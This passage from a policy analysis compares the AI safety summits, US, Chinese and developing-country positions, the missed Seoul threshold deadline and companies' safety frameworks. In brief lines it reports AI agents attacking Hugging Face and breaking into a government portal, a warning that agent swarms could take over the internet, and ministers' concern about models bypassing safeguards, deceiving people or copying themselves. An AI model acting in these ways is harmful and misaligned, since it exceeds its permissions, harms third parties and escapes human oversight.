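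A regulator, however, could have decided the doubtful cases without a commercial stake in the answer. Legislators can also require testing and reporting and let an agency set and update the technical details. Revising a promise can weaken it as easily as improve it, and the flexibility that Karnofsky values also allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

When the White House obtained its first company pledges in July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Starting with private sector commitments* (2023) that governments can revise soft law, as well as draft it, faster than statutes. Even Fauchet, who wants global rules, expects any standard to need revising within a year or two.

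Governments and companies can also make promises where no legislature would act. In New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" a day before his government's name appeared on the summit declaration. In Seoul, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates signed the same commitments as OpenAI and Google. No parliament has authority over all four, and Chatham House called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". This defence is strong for the world as a whole and for the US federal government, but weaker for the EU and California, whose legislatures did act.

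American consumer law may also give a public promise some force. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* points out that the pledges oblige companies to document their testing, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could use those documents as evidence. The law would do little, though, against a company that openly rewrote its policy before breaking its promise.

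### Critics who still want summits

Many people who hold this view want summits to continue alongside law. Russell called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and told Nolan he hoped they would begin "a process leading to binding international agreements". He said he attended because it helps if every government understands the problem. Bengio called the Seoul pledges an important step and, in the same sentence, asked for regulation.

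Others have proposed ways to move from voluntary promises to binding rules. A proposal in The Korea Times begins with pledges between companies, with independent evaluation, and leads to formal rules and an international enforcement body. When AI executives offered the G7 a shared standards framework, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

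Deshmukh and colleagues question whether civil society should engage with summits at all, when its most effective campaigns against the AI industry are national and local, including fights over data centres. They decided that the New Delhi summit was still worth using to challenge how governments and companies describe the problem.

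## The view that safety-centred global rules are the wrong aim, and where the three views part

Supporters of the summits and campaigners for binding law both want enforceable rules on frontier AI but disagree about how to reach them. Some governments object to that aim. The US administration under Donald Trump thinks international safety rules would make America lose its lead and give foreign officials power over American companies. Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America worry less about dangerous models than about having no computing power, models or trained people of their own. China also worries about exclusion, but it wants international rules as well.

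### The American case

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the speech, published as *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He attributed America's lead to its light regulation, and expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028. He contrasted this with Europe, where he said complying with the EU's data protection law costs small firms so much that some block European users. His government did not join the summit's statement (Daily Herald, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive regulation’ of AI at Paris summit*).

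*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should hold back a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", in which companies release products without asking first and the law deals with harms as they appear. That works well when failures are small and a court can put them right. The states at Bletchley feared catastrophic harm, which no court can undo, so much of the dispute is about which kind of harm frontier AI could cause.

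A year later Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, took the argument to New Delhi, where he explained why he rejected global governance in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that a policy focused on "speculative risks" protects dominant companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He said governance "must be local" to fit the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination, and warned that officials would use safety as an excuse for centralised control.

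Kratsios supported some rules. He called frameworks that protect the public interest "necessary" to earn people's trust, and wanted Congress to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He favoured updating existing rules, sector by sector. He opposed rules written by international bodies and rules aimed at dangers he considered unproven.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). At the United Nations the following week, he called international regulation of AI a "globalist scheme" (The Standard, *Trump beats 'America first' drum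 at UN as allies tread carefully*, 2026).

Trump repeated this in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also quotes him calling AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. He met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that day, and on 20 November he announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". He explained that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "may be too super". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he told Fox News both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

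It is hard to tell how significant this is. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this. The only earlier step, covered in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), was a September agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents.

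Even so, Trump's position in late November was narrower than in his September post. He still opposed rules from international bodies but was now open to a deal between the two leading powers.

### Testing the American arguments

The argument that rules slow the leader is strongest against a rule that only one country adopts. A rule that also bound China would slow both countries and, if it worked, preserve America's lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made roughly this point in September when he supported slowing down and asked Washington for help with "international coordination". The administration's best answer is that China might cheat without anyone noticing. This is a serious objection about verification, and Belfield's argument that inspectors can find data centres addresses it directly.

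Trump's claims are also in tension with each other. He says America leads "by a lot", but also that limits would let China overtake it. A large lead would leave some room for precautions. He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for super intelligence. This assumes that the winner stays in control of what it has built. Amodei doubts this, and wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

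Bessent argued that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that American labs at the frontier are the best defence. The first claim is wrong, because OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal, and other labs have since reported similar incidents. The second claim has some merit, because a stronger model can find security flaws for its owner to fix, but this defence offers little protection when the attacker is an American company's own system.

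Vance's suspicion of incumbents deserves more credit than it usually gets. He said in Paris that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes him saying in September 2026 that AI companies that back regulation seemed "like a bit of a Trojan Horse". Compliance does cost small firms proportionately more, but the rules discussed at the summits concern frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. The start-ups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect cannot pay for nearly enough computing to reach the EU's threshold.

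Incumbents can also write the rules when there is no law. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The document sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines of the end of the month for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Smaller developers had already complained about secrecy in August, around the time of a White House meeting with OpenAI, Google, Meta and other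 large companies, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). With legislation, a start-up can at least lobby lawmakers and read the statute.

The fear of foreign control does not apply to the summits, which have created no body with power over any company. It does apply to Belfield's proposed agency and, to some extent, to EU law, whose turnover-based fines could take money an American company earned at home. But if governance must be local, Europeans are entitled to set terms for what companies sell in Europe. Yet Vance told them that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Together, these two principles protect American self-government better than that of other countries.

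Kelemen (2026), in *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September that governments were losing power to a handful of private companies and individuals. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Shenzhen meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

Trump's alternative to rules is his own judgement. He said in September that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. Kratsios warned against "tyrannical control" in the name of safety, but a president who can block a product without a published rule has more room for arbitrary control than a regulator who must follow a statute and defend decisions in court.

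### The case for putting development first

India billed the New Delhi meeting as the first global AI summit in the global south, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Bletchley and Seoul concentrated on the dangers of models that a few companies in a few countries can build. The case for a different agenda is that the government of a poorer country, with few data centres and engineers, is more immediately worried that other countries will get better medicine, teaching and software from AI while its own firms and workers fall behind.

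Kratsios said America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while developing countries were falling further behind in their use of AI. He named a lack of finance and technical skill as barriers that richer countries face less.

Many countries are also excluded from making the rules. The UN advisory body's 2024 report looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global south, took part in none. The report also recommended an international scientific panel on AI, as Common Dreams noted in its coverage of New Delhi, and the UN has since created one. A government that had no part in drafting safety standards has reason to suspect that they serve the countries that did.

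Kratsios's claim that a focus on safety isolates developing countries is weaker, because his own list of barriers contains no safety rule. Money and skills would be scarce even if the Bletchley summit had never happened. Some safety measures could still harm developing countries, though. A strict duty to protect models from theft might stop developers from publishing models for anyone to download and adapt, which is the cheapest way for a poor country to get one. Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to countries outside an inspection system would hurt countries that lacked the money or staff to join. These are objections to particular designs, and negotiators could answer them with exemptions and help.

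The American offer is to sell the technology and help pay for it. Kratsios announced loans from several US agencies, a new World Bank fund and a corps of technical volunteers. He promised that American companies would build the infrastructure and the buyer would own it. Nine months later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he enforces that, he will withdraw the main part of the offer. The United States does support international agreements on supply. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, it and its partners affirm a shared interest in reliable supply chains for AI. But a government that buys everything from one country is exposed to changes in that country's policy, which is a good argument for building some capacity at home.

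### China's position

China's main statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. It holds that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groupings and using technological monopolies or sanctions to cut others off from the AI supply chain. It also calls for human control of AI, testing and risk assessment, and talks under the UN on an international governing body.

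China has since put more emphasis on development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. The Chinese government wants it to promote joint innovation, close the gap between rich and poor countries, and align national rules and technical standards. An action plan published alongside the proposal covers infrastructure, open-source models, energy and safety.

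Chinese leaders still talk about safety. In the summer of 2026, Xi called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The appeal to equal access also suits Beijing. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and an international norm against cutting countries off would help those companies a great deal. Vance warned in Paris that partnering with authoritarian governments means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". That is partly a competitor's sales pitch, but a standards body in Shanghai would give China influence over what content and surveillance count as acceptable. The proposal also treats poorer countries'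 access to AI as part of governance, which answers a complaint that the summits have not. China's opposition to exclusive groups is hard to reconcile with the Oxford memo's small core group, even though that group would include China.

### What poorer states could gain from safety rules

Poorer countries use frontier models even though they do not make them. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Few of their governments can test a model, so a rule requiring developers to allow independent tests, and testers to share the results, would give those governments information they could not afford to produce. A hospital with a small IT budget is also less able than a large bank to recover from an AI-enabled cyberattack.

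Older treaties combined the two aims. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA both inspects members and helps the poorer ones use it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and a fund paid much of the cost. Both treaties gave poor countries a reason to accept restrictions.

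The precedents do not guarantee a similar bargain on AI. Rich governments would have to pay for it, poorer ones would have to be at the negotiations to ask for it, and it would have to cover dangers that matter locally. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Amharic, so the companies' promise in New Delhi to test their systems in neglected languages is as much about safety as about development.

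### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much growth a country should give up to make a disaster less likely, and no evidence will settle that part. But all three views also depend on what has happened since 2023, and they differ on four questions.

The groundwork view holds only if governments and companies have kept most of their promises, including some that cost them money. Critics of voluntary pledges expect them to have kept only the ones that cost little. A good record would not settle the argument, because Trump, who called for "tremendous self-regulation", would take it as a reason to have no law at all. Governments that put development first would also want to count promises about computing power and training.

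Whether the new institutions have lasted matters most to supporters of the summits. If new governments closed the testing institutes or changed their purpose, much of the groundwork is lost. Poorer countries would ask whether the institutes shared anything with them.

A statute that contains a report's recommendations, and that legislators would not otherwise have written that way, is good evidence for the groundwork view. Reports that were praised but never used would support the critics. Under the American view, a report that changes the law can do harm if it leads legislators to regulate dangers that never appear.

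Campaigners for binding law need to show that companies behave differently under a statute than under a pledge. The American argument is that binding law would slow releases, reduce the number of start-ups and help rivals. For a user in Nairobi, how well EU law works also depends on whether a company that changes a model to comply sells the changed version everywhere.

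## What governments promised at each summit and what they did

Most statements in the official summit texts describe values, or intentions with no date and nobody in charge, so governments cannot break them. A few are specific enough to check. Governments kept their promises to meet again and to support research, but they missed their own deadline for proposing how much danger from frontier AI is too much.

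Leaders and ministers signed separate texts in Seoul, so the four summits produced five.

| Text | Worst outcome it names | Deadlines | Bodies and initiatives it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Meet again in 2024 | A research network, with no name yet |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | None; a "broad range of risks" | None | An international network on AI safety science |
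| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons | Proposals on thresholds, and the final scientific report, before the Paris summit | AI safety institutes |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | None; only risks to "information integrity" | None | Public Interest AI Platform; observatories on energy and on jobs; UN dialogue and scientific panel |
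| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None; the word "risk" does not appear | None | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI; Global AI Impact Commons; Trusted AI Commons; a network of science institutions |

### Bletchley: a warning and a date

The Bletchley Declaration describes the dangers of AI more starkly than any later text. Its signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also worried about losing control of systems that do not do what people intend, and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

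That agreement has some lasting value. When Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI policy should not focus on "speculative risks", he was disagreeing with a sentence the United States had endorsed in 2023.

The signatories were much vaguer about what they would do. In the UK government's published text, they agree to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", while accepting that national approaches may differ. A government could satisfy this with a strict law or with a strategy paper. The text also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which a country could cite to justify doing very little.

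Three of the promises were concrete enough to check. The signatories said they would meet again in 2024 and did within seven months. They resolved to support international research on frontier AI safety and backed the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chaired. They also resolved to bring in more countries, but the group shrank by one in Seoul, where Mexico and New Zealand joined the ministers' statement and Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign it.

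The signatories also expected to cooperate at "future international AI Safety Summits". No later host has used that name.

### Seoul: ministers set themselves a deadline

The agenda began to widen in Seoul, before the Paris summit that people often blame for moving the series away from safety. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the Seoul summit by saying it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity", as CSIS reported. The leaders' declaration calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and does not mention catastrophic or severe harm.

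Its most practical part is an annex in which the ten countries and the EU share an "ambition to develop an international network" to advance the science of AI safety. They formed the network, and the United States was chairing it at the time of the Paris summit, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI.

The ministers who met the next day were more specific about the dangers than anyone at Bletchley had been. In their statement, which the Australian government published, they described two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" people outside governments in obtaining chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission.

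They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose a severe risk if nobody took precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", but the ministers had said only that they hoped to have proposals to discuss. They had not named a country, institute or official to write the first draft. China had not signed, so even a successful draft would have lacked the formal support of one of the two leading AI powers.

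### What happened to the thresholds

Any proposal would first have had to choose between several kinds of threshold. One is based on how much computing a developer used to train a model. Officials can measure this easily and outsiders can verify it, but developers can find ways around it and it quickly goes out of date. Another is based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. A "red line" marks an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Regulators can also set the highest acceptable probability of an accident of a given size.

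Aviation uses the last approach. The American aviation regulator allows a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no comparable accident record from which to estimate such a number, and one general-purpose model can fail in many unrelated ways.

In the summer of 2024, the OECD opened a consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI on behalf of an expert group that Stuart Russell co-chaired (OECD, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*). That autumn, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

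Most of the experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and authorities to enforce them. They also thought a company should tell the public and other key parties when one of its systems crosses a threshold. They warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

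The experts did not agree on how to justify a threshold, how many levels to have, or what a company should do after crossing one, apart from reporting it. Governments would have had to settle all three points in a working proposal. Some of the experts doubted that thresholds suit frontier AI. The questionnaire did not include a direct question about this, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

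An OECD official presented the survey results on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, at a two-hour session on a campus outside the city. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentions the ambition that ministers had agreed in Seoul. Staff from the EU's AI Office and the British safety institute, which organised the session with the OECD, spoke alongside people from Google DeepMind, Meta and the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants thought the comparison with older industries was unfair to AI, while others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

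The account of the session, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with a list of open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" It carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD or its members. The survey paper followed in August 2025, six months after the summit.

Governments therefore took no joint proposal to Paris. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, concluded that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That is fair to the governments, whose Paris statement does not mention thresholds or explain what happened to the plan, but it is too harsh on the officials and researchers who had worked on the question.

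The experts' disagreements are a good reason for governments not to have fixed a final threshold by February 2025, but a weaker excuse for having no proposals, because a draft "for consideration" can contain open questions. Governments could also have drawn on the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, which offered them recommendations for the Paris summit, and on the thresholds several leading developers had already published for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A cautious draft could have started with biological weapons, which the ministers had already singled out.

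The EU wrote a threshold for training compute into its AI Act, but its legislators had settled on the figure before the Seoul summit. Most of the surveyed experts thought training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, and the EU does not use it that way. The maker of a model above the threshold has extra duties but may still sell it.

The promise to agree on shared thresholds is the best available test of the argument that governments keep only the easy promises. Holding another summit or backing a report required very little of them, but a shared threshold would have required them to agree on substance and perhaps, later, to restrict their own companies. They did not reach an agreement. The lack of a drafter and the change of host may have mattered as much as any reluctance, because no government was responsible for following up with the others.

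Campaigners were still urging governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines in September 2025, when they launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to a post on the OECD's AI site. The New Delhi Declaration, issued five months later, contains no thresholds or red lines.

### Paris: a broader text with fewer warnings

French president Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI more as an opportunity than a danger, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Anne Bouverot, the summit's lead organiser, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room, and companies and other participants gave presentations on safety frameworks in hotels across Paris.

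The statement's six priorities include wider access to AI, fair working conditions, environmental sustainability and avoiding "market concentration". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Russell, who had seen a leaked draft, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer, which had published the draft, reported that the final text was identical to it.

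The statement did say more than the earlier texts about matters such as AI's energy use, its effects on workers and the needs of poorer countries, and it had far more signatories. But the host could have done all this without dropping the warnings that its guests had already endorsed twice.

The official lists of signatories differ. The French presidency's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025) lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which is on the list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The French list also includes the UN, the OECD, a few research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face, which shows how little legal weight a signature carried.

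### Why Britain and the United States refused

Britain, unlike the United States, explained why it refused to sign the statement. In a written answer to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) said the government "agreed with much" of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. But it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

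Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said that refusing to sign put Britain's reputation for safe AI at risk, while the trade body UKAI hoped the refusal would help British firms work with American ones. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

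The British complaint describes the text accurately. A footnote in the French version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but earlier summits had the same limit, so that alone did not justify refusing to sign. The statement also left out misuse by criminals and terrorists, which the Bletchley and Seoul texts had covered.

The explanation is harder to accept after New Delhi, where a year later Britain endorsed a declaration that is even less clear about global governance and mentions "potential security aspects" only in passing. By then the United States had decided to endorse it too. The reasons Britain gave for staying out of the Paris statement would also have justified staying out of the New Delhi one, though this doesn't prove that Britain took its lead from Washington.

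The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, so the evidence about them is second-hand. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions reports that American officials disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". RUSI's commentary cites a report in The Times that Washington did not want the statement to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but mentions environmental impact and the United Nations.

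The New Delhi text fits these reports well. It omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and does not mention the UN, though it acknowledges AI's growing demand for energy. Indian negotiators may have removed the language the Americans had objected to, or may never have wanted it. Either way, the United States endorsed a text that committed it to less.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Canadian list. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several participants in the Bletchley process refused to sign by the end of the second day, but he does not name them. Some of the four may have been late rather than unwilling. All but Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi text.

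In July 2025 Twycross also wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but Britain still has no statute on frontier AI.

### What Paris set up

The signatories in Paris reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the UN. Both now exist, so this is one Paris promise that governments have plainly kept. The summit deserves only a little of the credit, because the UN General Assembly had already agreed to them in its Global Digital Compact.

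The summit's main creation was the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is meant to support projects that share data, models, computing power and training for the public good, and to reduce duplication among the many that already exist. Its nine founders were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, a more balanced group than the sixteen in the Oxford memo's proposed core. The founders were responding to a real complaint from poorer countries, but the statement gives no budget, deadline or number of projects by which to judge the platform.

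Governments also agreed to track AI's effects on energy use and jobs. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, would run an observatory on AI's electricity use, and a network of observatories would study its effect on jobs. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* also reports plans for a coalition for sustainable AI, meant to bring together leading companies. These bodies would help governments understand AI's effects, much as the scientific report does for safety, but they would not require anyone to use less electricity or keep more staff.

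### New Delhi: ten mentions of "voluntary"

India built its declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, which include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. In the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, but does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which was also non-binding.

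The signatories' new products included the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons would help countries copy successful uses of AI from one another, and the Trusted AI Commons would collect tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. A network would connect scientific institutions that use AI. There were also handbooks on training workers and building infrastructure.

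The governments only "take note" of most of these, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without adopting them. Nobody committed to pay for the products or use them by a certain date. The declaration has no promise specific enough to break, and it does not mention another summit.

Of the India summit's results, the Trusted AI Commons is closest to the earlier work on safety. In Seoul, ministers had planned for their institutes to share testing data and write testing guidelines together. India's approach has the advantage that a public collection of tools could reach many more countries, including those that cannot afford an institute. But developers do not have to use the tools, and governments did not agree to act on the test results.

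News reports put the number of endorsers at between 86 and 91, depending on their date and whether they counted organisations as well as countries. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS reported that three more countries had signed by 24 February, which brought the total to 91, made up of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, gave the same total in the second half of March.

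The list includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Getting them all to endorse one text is a diplomatic success, but it was only possible because the text requires nothing of them. The same issue of the magazine celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours.

### Money announced and money spent

Investment announcements drew some of the biggest headlines at both summits. In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for European AI. In New Delhi, Vaishnaw said that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

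All three figures are announcements, not records of spending. They also count different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the summits. Macron's total came from private investors, whereas von der Leyen announced a fund. Neither declaration mentions any of the sums, so an investor who withdrew would not break any promise governments made there. Companies also tend to save announcements for big events, and some of these projects would probably have gone ahead without a summit.

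A better measure would be how many data centres investors have finished, how much public money governments have paid out, and how much of either went beyond existing plans. If Trump carries out his threat to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, India will lose any part of its $250 billion total that relied on them.

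## Whether companies kept their promises

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to propose shared risk thresholds by the Paris summit, and companies promised to publish their own thresholds by then. The governments missed their deadline. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, twelve had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. Six of the twelve set thresholds and described when they would halt both development and release. By June 2026, according to a panel of experts, four of those six had weakened or dropped their promise to halt.

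### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain eight numbered promises under three headings. The companies agree to manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for doing so, and to let outsiders, including governments, see how (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy). To demonstrate this, each company had to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit.

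To manage risk, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They would then describe the safeguards that would keep each risk below its threshold. If no safeguard was good enough, they would not develop or release the model.

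Suppose a company decides that a model would be too dangerous if it could guide someone with basic science training through making a biological weapon. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company would add filters to block such requests, then pay experts to try to get around them. If the experts kept succeeding, the company would have to stop.

A note to the text adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that promises to avoid "unacceptable" harm without defining the term therefore does not meet the commitment it signed.

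The companies also affirmed a list of good practices, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated images and audio. The list is almost the same as the eight promises that American companies had made to the White House the year before.

One clause weakens all the others by stating that, because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to all eight promises "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this lets a company revise even the part of the fourth promise about not developing or releasing a dangerous model.

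### Who published a framework, and when

01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined the sixteen original signatories. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added the four companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* of the frameworks companies have published. Soon after the summit, it listed eleven, of which xAI's was only a draft. A version from late 2025 lists twelve.

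| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework in the index soon after the Paris deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Framework later in 2025 | NVIDIA; xAI, which replaced its draft in August |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by the end of 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

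Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), two of the six companies in the last row, had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Twelve therefore remains the best count, although the index does not cover the other four companies.

Companies that published no framework could argue that they were too far behind the leaders to have a dangerous model to write about, since the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But the promise to publish a framework had no such exemption, and Naver and Cohere, which are not leading developers either, each published one.

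The gaps also weaken the argument that voluntary promises can reach companies that no single parliament governs. By the end of 2025, the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published the documents they had promised, and neither had the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Location doesn't explain everything, since G42, also from the Emirates, did publish. In October 2025 Z.ai's chief executive signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, although his company still hadn't published what it had promised seventeen months earlier.

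Some assessors looked at more than whether a company had published a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the promise. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework.

### What the frameworks contain

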